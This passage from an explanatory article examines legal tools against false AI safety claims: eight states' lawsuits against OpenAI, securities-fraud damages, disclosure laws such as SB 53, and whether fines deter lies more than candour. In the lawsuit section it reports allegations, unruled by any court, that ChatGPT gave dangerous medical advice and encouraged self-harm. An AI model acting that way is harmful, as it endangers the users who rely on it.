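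The day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, technology leaders at the White House signed a voluntary "constitution" for policing themselves. President Trump called it "morally" binding, ABC News reported. It could still have some legal force, because a company that advertises compliance with a voluntary standard while ignoring it may be deceiving its customers.

#### Eight states against OpenAI

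On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws. According to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, they allege that the company put profit ahead of safety while misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. They also allege that the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm. No court has ruled on these allegations.

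OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that "no system is perfect" (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). Arab News notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

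The lawsuits could show how courts treat vague claims about testing, such as "We test our models carefully." Such a claim is hard to prove false, but it may become easier to judge whether the testing was adequate once lawyers can obtain the results and question the people who ran the tests. Even if the states lose, the cases may make more evidence public than SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish.

The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading claims. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*, Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has more safeguards. Those restrictions could cost OpenAI far more than a fine.

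Consumer cases can also lead to very large payments. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, Arab News reported. A payment of that size would deter a lie worth $1 billion if the liar had about a 6% chance of having to pay it. But the Meta case concerned alleged harm that had already happened. If a developer makes a false claim about a catastrophe that has not happened, there are no victims yet to compensate.

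#### Investors

US securities law bans materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling shares and other securities. Unlike the state AI laws, it lets private investors sue. In most fraud cases, they have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. They don't have to prove this when they sue the company over a false statement in the document it files when it first sells shares to the public.

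Damages depend on how much investors lost. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion loses 4% of its value when investors learn that a safety claim was false, and those who bought during the deception hold a tenth of the shares. They could claim up to $2 billion, which is more than the largest EU fine in the table. But the false claim must have affected the share price. If investors expect a hidden risk to hurt only third parties, and not to make the company pay, the price may hardly move when the risk is revealed.

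Securities law also gives developers some protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, except in a company's first public offering. A promise about future safety measures would be hard to challenge if the company also said that it may change its plans.

### Are disclosure laws worth having?

Supporters of SB 53 argue that voluntary disclosure is inadequate. The California Legislature found that major developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A legal requirement makes it harder for developers to stop reporting when it becomes inconvenient. It also creates a dated public record that an attorney general, a journalist or a former employee can compare with later events.

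Supporters also argue that developers should not be able to leave the public with the consequences of their mistakes. The Daily Herald reported that Governor JB Pritzker, who signed the Illinois law, warned against letting "a handful of actors" escape accountability and push the harm onto ordinary people.

Some critics think disclosure is too weak a response to the danger. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group made this objection to the House draft, and it also applies to the state laws. A developer that honestly reported a high risk of catastrophe could comply with SB 53 and still release the model, if its framework allowed this. The RAISE Act might have prevented that release before New York removed the act's ban on unreasonable risk.

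Other critics think the laws are too burdensome. Trump's executive order of December 2025 calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant" state ones, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with this goal, including by arguing that they burden trade between states. By May 2026, the Justice Department had set up a task force to bring these challenges, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

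The complaint about conflicting laws is weaker for SB 53 and its successors than for AI laws in general. The three states use almost the same definitions, and a developer can probably use one framework for all of them. Handling the differences, such as the deadlines for reporting incidents, should cost little for a company with $500 million in revenue. Small companies are exempt from most duties.

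A more serious objection is that disclosure laws may violate free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled topics such as hate speech, because it probably compelled them to express opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is also an opinion. The state could reply that SB 53 mostly requires a developer to describe its own tests and procedures, which is closer to factual information about a product.

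The ban on false statements may also discourage developers from talking about danger at all. The LessWrong discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the objection that companies are safest avoiding the subject in interviews and posts. SB 53 covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance, so a developer could in theory be fined for overstating a risk.

At today's levels, the fines could discourage candour more than lies. An honest developer with a 5% chance of a $1 million fine would expect to lose $50,000, so it would not publish a voluntary warning worth $20,000 in goodwill. The same fine would barely deter a liar with $100 million at stake. If the good-faith exemption cut the honest developer's chance of a fine to 0.5%, its expected loss would fall to $5,000 and it would publish the warning. The exemption is therefore worth keeping, even though it makes liars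 harder to punish. A legislature could offset this by raising the fine for deliberate lies.
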